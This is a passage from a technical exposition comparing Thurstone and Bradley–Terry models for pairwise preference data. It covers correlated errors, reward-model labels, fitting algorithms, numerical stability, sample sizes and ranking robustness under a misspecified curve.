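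To see why, suppose we add a very small independent Gumbel error to each of a person's utilities, which already contain the correlated normal errors. Given the normal errors, the choice probabilities follow a very steep logistic curve, so averaging over the normal errors gives a mixed logit. The added errors hardly change any choices. For example, with two independent standard normal errors and a lead of 0.5, the better option wins 63.8% of the time, and adding Gumbel errors with a scale of 0.1 lowers this to 63.7%. McFadden and Train remark that small normal errors would serve the same purpose but require more computation, so the Gumbel distribution is used here to make computation easier, not to describe how people choose.

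They acknowledge the theorem's limits. It doesn't specify which distribution of parameters to use or how many terms are necessary. The proof also uses polynomials in the options' attributes, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for the common mixed logit that is linear in a few measured attributes. If the normal part of the model is exactly right, the fit keeps improving as the Gumbel errors shrink, so the estimates never converge. They consider this last problem rare in practice because real models always leave something out.

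Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser model the dependence without random effects. They write Bradley–Terry as a log-linear model, a standard model for tables of counts, and add a term for each pair of comparisons that share an option. According to Cattelan, ordinary software can fit this model, but the number of extra terms can be large. Six options require 60 such terms, while the Thurstone–Takane model with equal fresh-error variances needs only 15 parameters to describe the dependence.

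### Six universities

Cattelan applies an independent Thurstone model and a Thurstone–Takane model to a survey of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics. For each of the 15 pairs of six universities, the students said where they would rather spend a semester abroad, or that they had no preference. For example, 186 students preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris, and 26 had no preference. The independent model treats all these answers as if they came from different people. Both models include a threshold below which a student reports no preference. The next table gives the scores, with Stockholm at zero and standard errors in brackets. Each Thurstone–Takane score and its standard error are divided by the standard deviation of the latent difference from Stockholm, to put both models in similar units.

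| University | Independent | Thurstone–Takane |
|---|---|---|
| London | 1.00 (0.04) | 1.08 (0.07) |
| Paris | 0.57 (0.04) | 0.54 (0.06) |
| Barcelona | 0.33 (0.04) | 0.33 (0.06) |
| St. Gallen | 0.32 (0.04) | 0.29 (0.06) |
| Milan | 0.24 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.06) |

The order stays the same and no score moves by more than 0.09. The standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6, close to the 1.5 that the formula for evenly matched options predicts. (The rescaling treats the correlations as known, so these standard errors are approximate.)

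Underestimating the standard error can change a conclusion about two close options. In a simpler fit that assumes independence and counts each undecided student as half a vote for each side, St. Gallen leads Milan by 1.98 standard errors, and Cattelan rejects the hypothesis that they are equal. If the true standard error is 1.5 times as large, the lead is only 1.3 standard errors, which is no longer convincing evidence of a difference. The direct comparison was nearly even, at 140 to 135.

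The estimated correlations range from 0.72 between Barcelona and Milan to −0.50 between Paris and St. Gallen. They make a prediction about undecided students that is easy to check. If a student's likings for two universities tend to rise and fall together, the difference between them is usually small, and more students should have no preference:

| Pair | Correlation | Undecided, observed | Independent model | Thurstone–Takane |
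|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona and Milan | 0.72 | 22% | 12% | 19% |
| London and Paris | 0.05 | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Paris and St. Gallen | −0.50 | 6% | 12% | 9% |

Barcelona and Milan had the most undecided students of all 15 pairs. The independent model predicts almost the same share of undecided students for all three pairs in the table, but the Thurstone–Takane model gets the differences roughly right. This is good evidence that the correlations are real, though the Thurstone–Takane model is still too simple. Cattelan notes that Böckenholt fitted the same data better by letting the threshold vary between students.

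The sizes and some of the signs of the correlations depend on convention. Cattelan reports another solution, with c = 1.13, that fits exactly as well. In that solution, the correlation between Paris and St. Gallen falls to −0.69, and the one between London and Barcelona changes from 0.06 to −0.06.

Language skills explain some of this variation between students. In a model that includes these skills, good Italian raises a student's score for Milan by 1.00, good Spanish raises Barcelona's by 0.83, good French raises Paris's by 0.65 and good English raises London's by only 0.14. An analyst who has such information can move part of the "error" into the score with either choice curve.

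Dependence matters less in some other data sets. Maydeu-Olivares fitted several models to 289 students' choices among four small cars and found that a model with uncorrelated likings of equal variance was sufficient. The students' likings still carried over strongly from one comparison to the next, with a latent correlation of about 0.45 between comparisons that shared a car. By contrast, when 96 women chose which of six celebrities they would rather talk to, two at a time, liking Barbara Bush was strongly correlated with liking Nancy Reagan, and the likings for three athletes were all positively correlated.

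### Estimating the dependence

The full likelihood for one Vienna student is the joint probability of all 15 answers. Cattelan replaces it with a pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of every two answers by the same student. Fifteen answers make 105 pairs of answers, and each pair needs only a two-dimensional normal probability. Because every answer appears in 14 pairs, the usual formula for standard errors would make the estimates look more precise than they are. Cattelan therefore bases the standard errors on how much the contributions to the pairwise likelihood vary between students. The estimates still converge to the true values as the number of students grows.

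To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Cattelan simulated 1,000 data sets in which 100 judges each compared all pairs of four options. The simulations compared pairwise likelihood with full maximum likelihood and with limited information estimation, the usual shortcut in this field, which first estimates win rates and correlations from the data and then finds the model that best reproduces them. In a Thurstone–Takane model with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8, all three methods did about equally well. The average estimated scores were within 0.01 of the true ones. The estimated correlations were also nearly right on average, but their standard deviations were up to 0.20, so 100 judges give only a rough idea of any single correlation.

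The methods differed more on a more complicated model, with unequal variances and extra inconsistency within each judge. Full maximum likelihood was the most accurate, although the optimiser sometimes stopped at a point that was not a maximum. The average pairwise-likelihood estimate was off by at most 16%, compared with 44% for limited information estimation. A few very large estimates caused most of this bias, and the median estimates were off by at most 4% for pairwise likelihood and 15% for limited information. For both methods, the 95% confidence intervals for the variances and covariances contained the true value only 91% to 94% of the time.

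Estimating a more general model requires more judges. In simulations with seven options, Maydeu-Olivares found that 100 judges were enough if the fresh errors had the same variance for every pair. When each pair had its own variance, the estimates of those variances were still biased by up to 28% with 500 judges, and he considered 1,000 necessary.

### What reward-model data allow

All of these methods rely on judges who compare many pairs from a small set of options. In reward-model data, most answers appear in only one pair, and usually one person labels that pair. With either choice curve, a developer cannot estimate the correlation within such a pair separately from the score difference. Suppose one answer is a copy of the other with one wrong date. Nearly everyone who notices the date will choose the correct version, so the model learns a large difference in reward, although the two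 answers might do almost equally well against a third. To detect this, a developer would need several people to compare all pairs from a set of three or more answers to the same prompt. Leaderboards are better suited to this because they compare the same language models repeatedly.

Labels on different pairs can be dependent if they come from the same person. Two such labels rarely have an answer in common, but both can reflect that person's taste, such as a liking for long answers. If a different person makes each comparison, the results are independent, as Cattelan notes, even if personal taste causes all the variation. But annotators usually label many pairs, and developers often don't know who labelled what.

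Suppose the effect of length varies normally between annotators, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 per 100 words, and the fresh error difference has a standard deviation of 1. The longer of two otherwise equal answers then wins with probability

Φ(0.5L/√(1 + 0.25L²))

where L is the difference in length in hundreds of words. This is 67% for a difference of 100 words and 84% for 1,000 words, and it can never rise above 84%, because 16% of annotators prefer shorter answers. A model with one weight on length for everyone, set to match the 67%, predicts 99.9% at 1,000 words under Bradley–Terry and practically 100% under Thurstone. About one label in six would then contradict a very large margin, and such labels pull much harder on a Thurstone fit.

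When labels are pooled, some annotators' taste for short answers looks much like careless annotation or heavy-tailed errors. A developer could use annotator identifiers to tell these explanations apart, because careless mistakes are spread over many annotators, while a taste for short answers shows up consistently in the same people. The developer could then add random effects to either model or let the reward depend on the annotator.

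Identifiers also matter when a data set stores an annotator's ranking of several answers as separate pairs. A ranking of four answers makes six pairs, but if the answers are about equally good, those six labels give only about as much information about score differences as 3.6 independent labels. Neither model can account for this unless the data set records which pairs came from the same ranking.

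## What does each model cost to fit?

Logit models are popular partly because they are easy to compute. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) gives this reason for the popularity of the model with Gumbel errors, and calls the model with normal errors "historically intractable" for rankings. For single pairs, however, the two models take almost the same amount of computation to fit.

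### Single pairs

In a reward model, nearly all the computation goes into running a large network on both answers. Turning the two scores into a choice probability takes negligible computation with either the Thurstone or the Bradley–Terry model.

If the scores form a table, most of the computation goes into maximizing the likelihood. Both log-likelihoods are concave in the scores, so a hill-climbing algorithm cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. They are concave because the second derivative of log F(m) is negative at every margin m. It is −σ(m)σ(−m) for the logit and −h(h + m) for the probit, where h = φ(m)/Φ(m) is the first derivative of log Φ(m). *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) proves more generally, for rankings as well as pairs, that the log-likelihood is concave whenever the errors have a log-concave density, meaning one whose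 logarithm is concave. Normal and Gumbel densities are log-concave. The paper also lists the Cauchy distribution as an example, but its density isn't log-concave.

For Bradley–Terry, Zermelo had already found a very simple algorithm. Let Wᵢ be the number of wins of option i, Nᵢⱼ the number of times i and j met, and wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) the current worth of i. Then repeat

new wᵢ = Wᵢ / (sum over j of Nᵢⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ))

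until the worths stop changing. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why this works. The awkward terms in the log-likelihood are those of the form −log(wᵢ + wⱼ), because they involve two worths at once. But the logarithm always lies below its tangents, so for any positive x and y

−log x ≥ 1 − log y − x/y

with equality when x = y. Taking y as the current value of wᵢ + wⱼ and replacing each awkward term by the right-hand side gives a lower bound that touches the log-likelihood at the current worths. Each worth now appears in its own terms, and maximising the bound gives exactly Zermelo's update. Any step that raises the bound must also raise the log-likelihood. Hunter calls such methods MM algorithms, for minorisation–maximisation. They need no step size and no matrix inversion, but they can slow down a lot near the maximum.

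Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equations into a different update. With wins(i, j) for the number of times i beat j, it is

new wᵢ = (sum over j of wins(i, j) × wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ)) / (sum over j of wins(j, i)/(wᵢ + wⱼ))

This gives the same scores, sometimes more than a hundred times faster. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that the speed depends on updating the worths one at a time. Suppose A beat B in three out of four comparisons, and both worths start at 1. Updating A first gives it a worth of 3, and B then stays at 1, so the ratio is 3 after one round, which is correct. Updating both at once gives 3 and 1/3, a ratio of 9. The next round returns both worths to 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

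Newman also gives each score a logistic prior, because options that won or lost every comparison would otherwise have no finite score. This is equivalent to giving each option one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent with a score of zero, so it adds almost no computation.

The probit has no update based on win totals, but a simple EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm can fit it. For each comparison, we don't observe the margin by which the chosen option's score plus error exceeded the other's. The algorithm fills in the margin's expected value given the choice, m + φ(m)/Φ(m), where m is the current estimate of the chosen option's score minus the other's. It then re-estimates the scores by ordinary least squares and repeats. This also raises the likelihood at every step. Standard regression software fits either model to a few hundred options very quickly.

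### Computing log Φ

The probit loss requires some care with rounding. The textbook formula is Φ(m) = (1 + erf(m/√2))/2, where erf is the error function. At margins below about −5.5 in single precision and −8.4 in double precision, erf is so close to −1 that a computer stores it as exactly −1. The computed Φ is then zero, the loss is infinite and the gradient involves a division by zero. During training, one label with such a margin can turn all the parameters of a network into invalid numbers.

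Adding a small constant such as 10⁻⁸ to Φ before taking the logarithm prevents the crash but changes the model, so the labels that should affect the fit most have almost no effect. At a margin of −8, the gradient of the log-likelihood should be 8.1, but with the constant it is about 0.0000005.

The proper solution is to take out the factor that becomes too small before computing anything else. The scaled complementary error function, erfcx(x) = exp(x²)(1 − erf(x)), has its own numerical routine and falls only about as fast as 1/x. For a contradicted margin of −z,

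log Φ(−z) = −z²/2 + log(erfcx(z/√2)/2)

and the pull is √(2/π)/erfcx(z/√2). At z = 40, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻³⁵⁰, too small for double precision, but the formula correctly gives a logarithm of −804.6.

The logit has a milder version of the same problem. In log(1 + exp(−m)), the exponential overflows in single precision when the margin m is below about −88 logits. Writing the loss as max(0, −m) + log(1 + exp(−|m|)) avoids this. Common numerical libraries include stable routines for both losses.

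### Choices among several options

With Gumbel errors, a person picks option i out of K options with probability wᵢ divided by the sum of all K worths. Ranking the options amounts to picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, so the probability of a ranking is a product of K − 1 such fractions. This is the Plackett–Luce model. For three options with worths 4, 2 and 1, the most likely ranking has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%.

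The MM algorithm extends to rankings with little change. Hunter fitted the Plackett–Luce model to the 36 NASCAR car races of 2002, after removing four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered. For the remaining 83 drivers, the MM algorithm needed 26 iterations and 0.22 million arithmetic operations. A safeguarded version of Newton's method needed 10 iterations but 14.45 million operations. Inverting one matrix for Newton's method took 1.13 million operations, five times the MM algorithm's total. Hunter notes that 26 iterations is surprisingly few and that several hundred are common.

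Option i is the best if all K − 1 differences between its sum and the others' are positive. With normal errors, the probability of this is an integral over K − 1 dimensions. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 100 million points for five options and 10¹⁸ for ten. If the errors are independent, one can instead fix the sum of option i at some value x, multiply the probabilities that each rival falls below x, and average over x, which is a one-dimensional integral. One can also calculate the probability of a ranking with a series of one-dimensional integrals. These shortcuts don't work with general correlations, which are a main reason to use normal errors.

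Economists usually estimate such integrals with the GHK method, which Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane developed around 1990. It handles the conditions one at a time. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, are equally good with independent errors, and we want the probability that A ranks first, which is 1/3. A's leads over B and C have a correlation of 1/2, because both contain A's error.

1. A beats B with probability 0.5.
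2. Draw a lead over B from the positive half of its distribution, for example 0.67 standard deviations.
3. Given this lead, A's lead over C has a mean of 0.335 and a standard deviation of 0.866, so A beats C with probability Φ(0.387), or 0.65.
4. Multiply the two probabilities to get 0.325.

The average over many such draws converges to 1/3. Another method is to simulate all three errors and count how often A comes first, but each draw then contributes only a zero or a one. In this example, one GHK draw is as informative as about 70 of these simpler draws. Reusing the same random numbers also makes the GHK estimate change smoothly with the scores, so gradient methods can maximise it. With too few draws, the fitted scores are biased, because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average.

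### Monte Carlo EM for rankings

Azari Soufiani and colleagues avoid computing these probabilities. They extend the EM algorithm to rankings, where they know of no formula for the expected sums, so they sample them using Gibbs sampling. For every voter, the algorithm keeps one sum per option, in the same order as the voter's ranking. It repeatedly picks one sum and redraws it from a normal distribution restricted to the gap between its neighbours. Each option's new score is the average of its sampled sums over all voters.

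In tests on simulated rankings of five or ten options, three EM iterations and 4,000 samples were usually enough to find the right order. Another test used votes from a real election with 280 voters and 15 candidates. Orders estimated from half of the votes had an average Kendall correlation of just above 0.4 with the order from all votes, where 1 means identical orders. The paper describes this as a fair estimate, but the agreement is rather weak.

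They then compared normal errors with Plackett–Luce on the election and on a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They fitted both models to small random samples of rankings and tested the predictions on 100 other votes. With samples of 50 rankings, the normal model differed from Plackett–Luce as follows (standard deviations in brackets):

| Measure | Sushi | Election |
|---|---|---|
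| Log-likelihood of the 50 rankings | +22.6 (6.3) | +44.8 (15.8) |
| Log-likelihood of 100 other votes | +40.1 (5.1) | +87.4 (30.5) |
| BIC (lower is better) | −6.1 (12.6) | −50.5 (31.6) |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises extra parameters. With only 10 rankings, none of the differences were statistically clear.

The better predictions are good evidence for this normal model but poor evidence for normal errors as such, because the model had a separate variance for every option, while Plackett–Luce gives all options the same spread. The normal model's advantage may come entirely from the unequal variances. To isolate the shape of the errors, one would have to compare Plackett–Luce with a normal model whose variances are all equal. On the sushi data, the BIC doesn't clearly favour either model. The paper also reports differences in the Akaike criterion of −35.2 for sushi and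 −79.6 for the election, but these seem to include only half the usual penalty. The BIC figures imply ten extra parameters, so the differences should be −25.2 and −69.6. Estimating the variances also means that the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to be concave.

On an ordinary PC of the time, 100 EM iterations took 13.3 seconds per voter, or about an hour for the whole election, which is slow for 280 votes. Sampling for different voters can run in parallel, but Plackett–Luce needs no sampling.

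### Averaging over uncertain scores

The advantage shifts to the probit when the scores are uncertain. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for the scores, usually normal, and updates it with the observed choices. It then predicts a new comparison by averaging the choice probability over all plausible score differences.

Suppose the difference D between the scores of i and j is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the error difference e is normal with mean zero and standard deviation d. Option i wins if e < D, or equivalently if e − D is negative. If D and e are independent, e − D is normal with mean −μ and variance d² + τ², so

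P(i over j) = Φ(μ/√(d² + τ²))

Uncertainty about the scores therefore acts like extra noise and pulls the prediction towards 50%. The same formula gave the win rate of long answers when annotators differed in how much they preferred length.

The logit has no such formula, but a common approximation is σ(μ/√(1 + πτ²/8)), derived by matching the slopes of the logistic and probit curves at zero. For an expected lead of 2 logits with a standard deviation of 2, the approximation gives 77.7% and numerical integration gives 77.5%. Ignoring the uncertainty would give 88%. The probit's closed form is convenient, but for a single pair the logit loses very little accuracy without it.

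Updating is also easier with the probit. After i wins a comparison, the distribution of D is no longer normal, but its mean and variance have simple formulas. With c = √(d² + τ²), the mean rises by (τ²/c) × φ(μ/c)/Φ(μ/c). Some online rating systems use formulas like these to replace the exact distribution with a normal one after every game.

Chu and Ghahramani applied the probit average to preference learning with Gaussian processes in 2005. A Gaussian process is a joint normal prior for the scores of all options, in which similar options have correlated scores. Comparing two options therefore also provides information about similar ones that nobody has compared. Their method finds the most probable scores given the data, approximates the uncertainty around them by a normal distribution (the Laplace approximation), and uses the probit average to predict new comparisons. Only the prediction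 step uses the closed form of the probit average, and the first two steps work just as well with a logit.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) uses this method to help people choose a language model. In each round, two models respond to the user's prompt and the user picks the better response. The system, CUPID, isn't told whether the user cares most about cost, accuracy or style, so it assigns a weight to each possible objective. After every choice, it uses the probit to compute directly the probability of that choice under each objective, averaged over the uncertain scores, and multiplies the objective's weight by that probability.

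The paper justifies the probit by saying that Bradley–Terry methods mainly produce point estimates and offer little support for measuring uncertainty. This is too harsh, since the Laplace approximation works for the logit too. In simulations with 25 models and 20 artificial users, CUPID found a suitable model in every run, while a baseline with Bradley–Terry scores, modelled on Chatbot Arena, did so in 13 runs. But CUPID also used written feedback, a penalty on expensive models and a different rule for choosing pairs, so we can't tell from this result which curve is better. The probit calculations were at least fast. With 125 models, CUPID's own computation took 0.7 seconds, much less than the language models took to respond.

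### Sampling the scores

The Laplace approximation can be poor when the distribution of a score is skewed, for example because an option has won all of its few comparisons. Sampling from the exact distribution avoids this problem. For the probit, Albert and Chib published a simple method in 1993 that alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current scores, draw the latent difference behind each judgement from a normal distribution restricted to the side that agrees with the choice.
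2. Given these differences, draw new scores. This is an ordinary regression with normal errors, so the scores have a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance.

The logit had no equally simple counterpart with a normal prior until 2013, when Polson, Scott and Windle introduced Pólya–Gamma variables. They showed that

σ(m) = ½ exp(m/2) × the average of exp(−ωm²/2)

where ω is a positive random variable with a Pólya–Gamma distribution. For a fixed ω, the product of the two exponentials is a normal curve in m. One can therefore draw an ω for each judgement, then draw the scores from a normal distribution, and repeat. Like the method of Albert and Chib, this samples from the exact distribution in the long run.

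The probit still has a small advantage in speed. In the Albert–Chib method, the covariance matrix in the second step is the same in every round, so one can factorise it once and reuse it. In the Pólya–Gamma method, the matrix depends on ω and needs a new factorisation in every round. The difference in speed matters for thousands of options but not for a few dozen.

### The cost in comparisons

Annotators' time often costs more than computation, and the choice of curve affects that cost when the options are far apart. When a score difference is inferred from an estimated win rate, a small error in the win rate produces an error in the score difference equal to the win-rate error divided by the slope of the choice curve. At a difference of three probit units, the Thurstone curve has a slope of only 0.0044, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the win rate changes the inferred difference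 by 0.23 units, compared with 0.0025 units for evenly matched options.

Win rates close to 100% also vary less from sample to sample, which compensates for part of this. With n comparisons, the standard error of the score difference is approximately

√(F(1 − F)/n)/F′

where F is the choice curve and F′ its slope. On the matched scale, a standard error of 0.25 probit units requires the following numbers of comparisons:

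| Score difference (probit units) | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 22 |
| 1 | 36 | 42 |
| 2 | 120 | 180 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 920 |
| 4 | 28,000 | 5,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because we would expect only about one upset in 28,000 comparisons under Thurstone and five or six in 5,000 under Bradley–Terry. For gaps of up to three units, neither model needs many more comparisons than the other.

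Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove error bounds that cover both models. Let B be the distance between the highest and lowest scores (they use B for half this distance). Their bounds depend on the smallest curvature of the loss between −B and B, which shrinks about as fast as the smallest slope of the choice curve. For the logit the slope at B is roughly exp(−B), and for the probit it is exp(−B²/2)/√(2π). They also prove that without a limit on B, the worst-case error is unbounded, because no fixed number of comparisons can determine probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

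*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version, gives explicit constants for the upper bounds on the mean squared error. Each bound is a constant times the number of options divided by the number of comparisons. For scores that span two units, the constant is about 120 for Bradley–Terry and 10,000 for Thurstone. For four units, it is about 4,400 and 5 billion. Each model's scores are in its own unit, so the same span means more lopsided pairs under Thurstone. The bounds are also very loose. They have to hold even if every comparison is as lopsided as possible, and they are far above the corresponding lower bounds. They correctly show that a wide range of scores hurts the probit model more, but they aren't useful for planning an experiment.

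Adding intermediate options can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. To measure a gap of four units, one can add three options, spaced one unit apart, and compare only neighbours. The same standard error of 0.25 for the whole gap then takes about 580 comparisons in total under Thurstone and 680 under Bradley–Terry, instead of 28,000 and 5,000. But errors add up along the chain, so it shouldn't be too long. Shah and colleagues show that for d options, the worst-case squared error grows at least like d³ if people compare only neighbours in a chain, and like d² if they compare all pairs equally often.

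The range of scores also matters in the theory of learning from human feedback, although some results don't show this explicitly. In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) ask several people about each pair and convert the share of votes into a reward difference with the inverse of the choice curve. They assume this inverse has a slope of at most L, so the choice curve has a slope of at least 1/L. Their error bound treats L as a constant, which makes the bound look moderate. But if rewards can differ by up to H, L is at least about exp(H) for the logit and √(2π) exp(H²/2) for the probit. With H = 5, again in each model's own unit, this is about 150 for the logit and 670,000 for the probit.

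Under Bradley–Terry, earlier guarantees for algorithms that collect comparisons while they learn required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the largest reward, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. In practice, one response is often almost certain to beat another, which implies a very large reward range and makes those guarantees useless. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out this problem and presents the first algorithm whose guarantee avoids the exponential growth. Learning a good policy under the logistic curve therefore doesn't require exponentially many comparisons, though measuring a large reward gap by direct comparison still does.

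## If the assumed curve is wrong, does the order of the scores survive?

More comparisons reduce sampling error, but they cannot correct a wrong choice curve. Suppose judges follow Thurstone's model and an analyst fits Bradley–Terry. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, as comparisons accumulate, the fit approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities. Some predictions can therefore stay slightly wrong however much data there is. This may not matter to someone who only wants a ranking, as long as the scores are in the right order. With unlimited data, whether the order is right depends mainly on which pairs people compared.

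### When every pair meets equally often

Take three options with true scores of 0, 1 and 2 in probit units. Each beats the one below it 84.1% of the time, and the best beats the worst 97.7% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are −1.73, 0 and 1.73. The two gaps are equal by symmetry, and their size a follows from the rule that the best option's expected wins must equal its actual wins:

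σ(a) + σ(2a) = 0.841 + 0.977

The fitted model gives the better of two neighbouring items an 84.9% chance of winning, and the best item a 96.9% chance of beating the worst. Both probabilities are off by less than one percentage point, and the fitted scores put the items in the right order.

The order is right in every design of this kind, for any number of options. Win totals are sufficient statistics under Bradley–Terry, so the fit ranks the options here by total wins. An option with a higher true score has a better chance against every opponent, so it wins more comparisons.

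*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) contains a proof that extends this to other fitted curves. If option a is truly better than b but the fit puts b higher, swapping only their fitted scores gives the higher score to the option with more wins and fewer losses against every opponent. This raises the likelihood, so the original fit wasn't the best one. The argument requires only that the curve is increasing, so it also works for a Thurstone fit to logistic data.

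The result also holds when some pairs meet more often than others, as long as a and b have the same schedule, meaning that a meets each third option as often as b does. An analyst who worries about the order of two particular options can protect it by giving them the same schedule.

The argument requires all pairs to follow one common curve. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies by their measured performance, gives a counterexample. One policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, and another has an average score of 0.85. The erratic policy wins about 70% of their direct comparisons, and Bradley–Terry ranks it first, with more confidence as data accumulate. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the ranking, because the erratic policy has the lower average but wins more often.

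### When some pairs never meet

The order can fail when options have different opponents. Suppose there are four options, and people compare only three of the six pairs:

| Pair | True lead (probit units) | Win rate | Bradley–Terry lead (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 2.2 | 98.6% | 4.26 |
| B over D | 1.2 | 88.5% | 2.04 |
| D over C | 1.2 | 88.5% | 2.04 |

With C at zero, A's true score is 2.2 and B's is 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4, so B is better and would beat A 58% of the time. But Bradley–Terry gives A 4.26 and B 2.04 + 2.04 = 4.08. It ranks A first and predicts that A would win 55% of their comparisons.

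No test of fit can detect this mistake, because Bradley–Terry reproduces all three win rates exactly. The comparison graph, which links each pair of options that were compared, has no cycles here. A was compared only with C, so its score can be adjusted freely until the model matches A's win rate against C. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the best fit always matches the win rate of an option compared with only one other, provided that each of the two won at least once. Removing such options one at a time shows that any curve fits a graph without cycles perfectly. Thurstone and Bradley–Terry therefore have the same likelihood here, although they rank different options first.

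They disagree because the two curves chain probabilities differently. If i meets k and k meets j, a model with choice curve F predicts

P(i over j) = F(F⁻¹(P(i over k)) + F⁻¹(P(k over j)))

where F⁻¹ converts a probability back into a score difference. Two steps of 90% each imply 98.8% under the logistic curve and 99.5% under the normal curve. Read the other way, a direct lead of two probit units corresponds to 3.76 logits, but two leads of one unit add up to only 3.34. When the data are truly normal, Bradley–Terry therefore overrates an option whose lead comes from one lopsided pair, compared with an option whose lead adds up over several closer pairs. A Thurstone fit to logistic data makes the opposite mistake.

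The larger the leads, the larger the true gap that a wrong curve can reverse. In the example, Bradley–Terry wrongly puts A first when B's true score, made up of two equal steps, is between 2.2 and about 2.49. When the options are nearly even, a wrong curve can reverse only near-ties. If A's direct lead over C were 0.5 units, B's true score would have to be between 0.5 and 0.504 for the same mistake to occur.

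A few direct comparisons between A and B can also correct the order. If they meet even 3% as often as each of the other pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. This is enough because the fit can lower A's score a lot while changing A's predicted win rate against C by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Sampling error can easily hide the effect of the curve. With 1,000 comparisons for each of the three pairs, a Thurstone fit still puts A first about 6% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit does so about 70% of the time. With fewer comparisons, the two rates are closer together.

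Estimating the curve from the data cannot settle the order of A and B in the example, because every curve fits the three win rates equally well. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) takes this approach and allows any curve that never decreases. The fitted curve can have flat stretches, so two options with different scores may have a predicted win rate of exactly 50%. The paper therefore ranks options by the sum of their predicted win probabilities instead of by their scores. Kallus (2025), *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives policy-training methods without a fixed curve. These methods rely on groups of three answers in which every pair is compared.

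Counting wins doesn't solve the problem either, because A's record partly reflects its weak opponent. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that when some pairs are never compared, a ranking by wins can be wrong even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

### Near-certain preferences

A small error in a near-certain win rate can cause a large error in a chained prediction, even with the right curve. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example in which i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. Suppose two Bradley–Terry models learn the second number exactly but learn 98.01% and 99.99% for the first. Both are within one percentage point of the truth. The first model then predicts that i beats j 50% of the time, and the second predicts 99.5%. (The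 paper prints 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

The same two errors under Thurstone's model lead to predictions of 50% and 95%, which is only slightly better. To compare the curves more generally, one can differentiate the chaining formula. A small change in P(i over k) changes P(i over j) by a factor of

F′(sᵢ − sⱼ)/F′(sᵢ − sₖ)

where F′ is the slope of the curve. The denominator is tiny when i almost always beats k. At the original values of 99% and 2%, the factor is about 22 for the logistic curve and 14 for the normal curve. The logistic curve is more sensitive because its heavier tail spreads the last percentage point of probability over a longer range of scores.

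Xu and Kankanhalli prove that for any smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing curve, the factor can be arbitrarily large if the known preferences are close enough to certain. They see a trade-off between representing very strong preferences accurately and making stable predictions about pairs that nobody compared. Rankings of three or more options are less sensitive by their measure, but they take more work to collect.

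They also tested whether a language model shows this instability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every data set, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The rate at which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. They trained three models per data set and asked each question 200 times. The models' preference for the missing pair jumped from near 0 to near 100% after fairly small changes in the data, but not all the jumps occurred where the formula predicts them. They suggest that existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation may explain this. The experiment is good evidence that predictions about missing pairs can be unstable, but weaker evidence that chaining is the cause.

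### Scores computed from features

When the score is a weighted sum of features, a wrong curve can do little harm to the order of the scores. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which a choice model with the wrong error distribution still recovers the true weights up to a common factor, which doesn't affect the order of any two answers. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a similar result for regression in general. Their result requires a condition on the features and a loss that is convex and has a proper minimum on average.

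Let x be the difference between the features of two answers, β the true weights, and b any other weights. The label depends on x only through the true score difference βx. Among pairs with the same βx, the value of bx usually varies. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing bx with its average over those pairs cannot increase the expected loss. If that average is always the same multiple of βx, say cβx, then the weights cβ do at least as well as b. The best weights are therefore a multiple of the true ones.

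The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry losses are both convex in the margin, so whether the theorem applies depends on the features. For every b, the average of bx given βx must be a linear function of βx. This is true if the feature differences have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a joint normal distribution. Li and Duan show that in this case, after a suitable rescaling, the usual tests also remain valid for questions that don't depend on the scale, such as whether length has any effect.

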